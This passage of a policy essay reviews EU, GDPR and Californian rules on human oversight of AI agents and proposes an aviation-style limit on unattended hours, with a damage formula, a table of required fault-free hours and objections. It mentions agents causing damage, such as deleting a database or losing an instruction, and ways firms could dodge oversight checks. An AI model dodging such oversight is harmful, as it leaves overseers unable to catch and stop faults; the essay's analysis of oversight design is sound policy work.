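The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains the best-known legal duty to oversee AI. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight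 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties cover only high-risk uses, such as some systems for hiring, credit or critical infrastructure. They would usually cover an agent that ranks job applicants overnight but would not cover one that moves a shop's customer database. Most of the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

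An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already restricts some unattended decisions. With certain exceptions, Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm that lets an agent reject loan applications unattended may therefore need to involve a person. But Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals, so it offers little protection against an agent that deletes a database.

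The United States has no general federal law that requires a person to oversee a commercial AI agent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These include cyberattacks, theft or extortion that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if they could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law applies to developers and doesn't require their customers to have anyone on call.

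None of these oversight duties becomes stricter when a run is longer, starts at night or leaves nobody able to respond for ten hours. California's deadlines are for reporting an incident, not for stopping it. The AI Act comes closest, because Article 14 requires oversight proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A regulator could reasonably argue that a ten-hour unattended run therefore needs more safeguards than a ten-minute one. But the Act sets no time limit, so a firm can't tell from it whether an agent may run all night.

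The law also gives firms little reason to collect the evidence that such a rule would need. Under the 60-minute limit, airlines that wanted to fly shorter routes across the ocean first had to prove that their engines were reliable. A firm that wants to run an ordinary business agent overnight usually faces no similar limit, so it doesn't have to prove that the agent is reliable first.

### A rule based on unattended hours

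Legislators could write a rule that sets the longest permitted gap between human checks. One way to calculate it starts from the expected damage while a fault waits for someone to arrive, which is rλH²/2. As before, r is the damage per hour, λ is the number of faults per hour, and H is the length of the gap. Suppose the rule allows an expected loss of B for each gap. If the agent has worked for N hours without a serious fault, the 95% upper bound on λ is 3/N, so the firm needs

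N = 3rH² / (2B)

clean hours before it can leave the agent alone for H hours.

The firm would need a shorter record if someone could always respond to a fault. If an automatic check and an on-call engineer together end any fault within R hours, the expected damage is rλHR, and the firm needs only 3rHR/B clean hours. The table uses the migration's damage rate of $1,000 an hour, a permitted loss of $50 and a response within one hour.

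| Longest gap between human checks | Clean hours needed with nobody on call | Clean hours needed with a one-hour response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | Not needed |
| 10 hours (a weeknight) | 3,000 | 600 |
| 58 hours (a weekend) | About 101,000 | About 3,500 |

A reliable response reduces the record required for a weekend by a factor of 29. The rule also requires a shorter record for low-stakes work. If a fault did only $10 of damage an hour, 30 clean hours would be enough for a weeknight with nobody on call.

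The formula leaves out immediate losses, so the rule would also have to require staging or a spending cap for irreversible actions. If no human checked the agent within the permitted gap, it would have to pause in a safe state. To verify the promised response, an inspector could send a test alarm at 03:00 and measure how long the firm took to pause the agent.

Firms would report serious faults within 96 hours, as airlines do, and a fault would shorten the permitted gap until they found the cause. A firm that adopted a new model, tool or type of task would keep only part of its old record. If several firms reported the same fault in one model, the regulator could shorten the gap for all of them, as the FAA did for the 787s.

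Agents could earn longer gaps between checks in stages, starting with hourly checks. However, some faults appear only in long runs. Summer Yue's agent worked for weeks on a test inbox before it lost an instruction on the real one. Full-length test runs, like the FAA's maximum-length diversions, would help find such faults.

### The case against such a rule

The most obvious objection is cost. A firm that needs 600 clean hours of overnight work would have to supervise the agent for about 60 nights. If an engineer costs $1,000 a night, that is $60,000 before the agent saves any labour. The firm could collect much of the record during the day, when its engineers are already at work, but a small firm that migrates a database once a year would never reach 600 hours by itself. Airlines can rely on an engine's worldwide record because thousands of flights use it in similar ways. AI vendors could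 pool their customers' records, but customers give their agents very different work and may not want to disclose their failures.

The numbers in the formula would also be open to dispute. A firm has an interest in estimating the damage at $100 an hour instead of $1,000, which would cut the required record by 90%. A regulator could set standard figures for each type of work, but those would be too high for some firms and too low for others.

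Firms could also avoid the rule by describing a run as attended because an engineer has a phone at home, or by splitting a ten-hour job into ten one-hour runs. The aviation rule prevents the second tactic because it measures the distance from help, however many flights an airline makes. A rule for agents should likewise measure the time since a person last checked the work. Test alarms would expose some false claims that a person is on call, but they would not show whether someone who acknowledged a prompt had looked at anything.

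Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, almost 14 years after the Pentagon's first directive. The meaning of "serious fault" could stay contested too, especially when a firm loses its permission to run agents overnight after such a fault. To keep that permission, firms might record fewer failures or look for them less carefully.

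Careful firms could also lose business. If one company spends two months earning permission while its rival labels every run attended, the rival finishes work sooner and charges less. Companies in countries without the rule would have the same advantage. Liability and insurance could offset some of this by making careless firms pay more, although they work poorly for losses too large to pay or too hard to trace.

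These objections are strong against a rule for every agent that sorts email or tests code, but weaker for power grids, hospitals and payment systems, where regulators already inspect operators and a failure could harm many people. These sectors have fewer firms to inspect, many of the firms already have staff on duty at night, and rivals in the same country face the same regulator. A regulator could begin by requiring only the response time and the safe state, which don't depend on a long record. It could then collect fault reports for a few years before deciding how many fault-free hours an agent needs before it may run unattended for a weekend.
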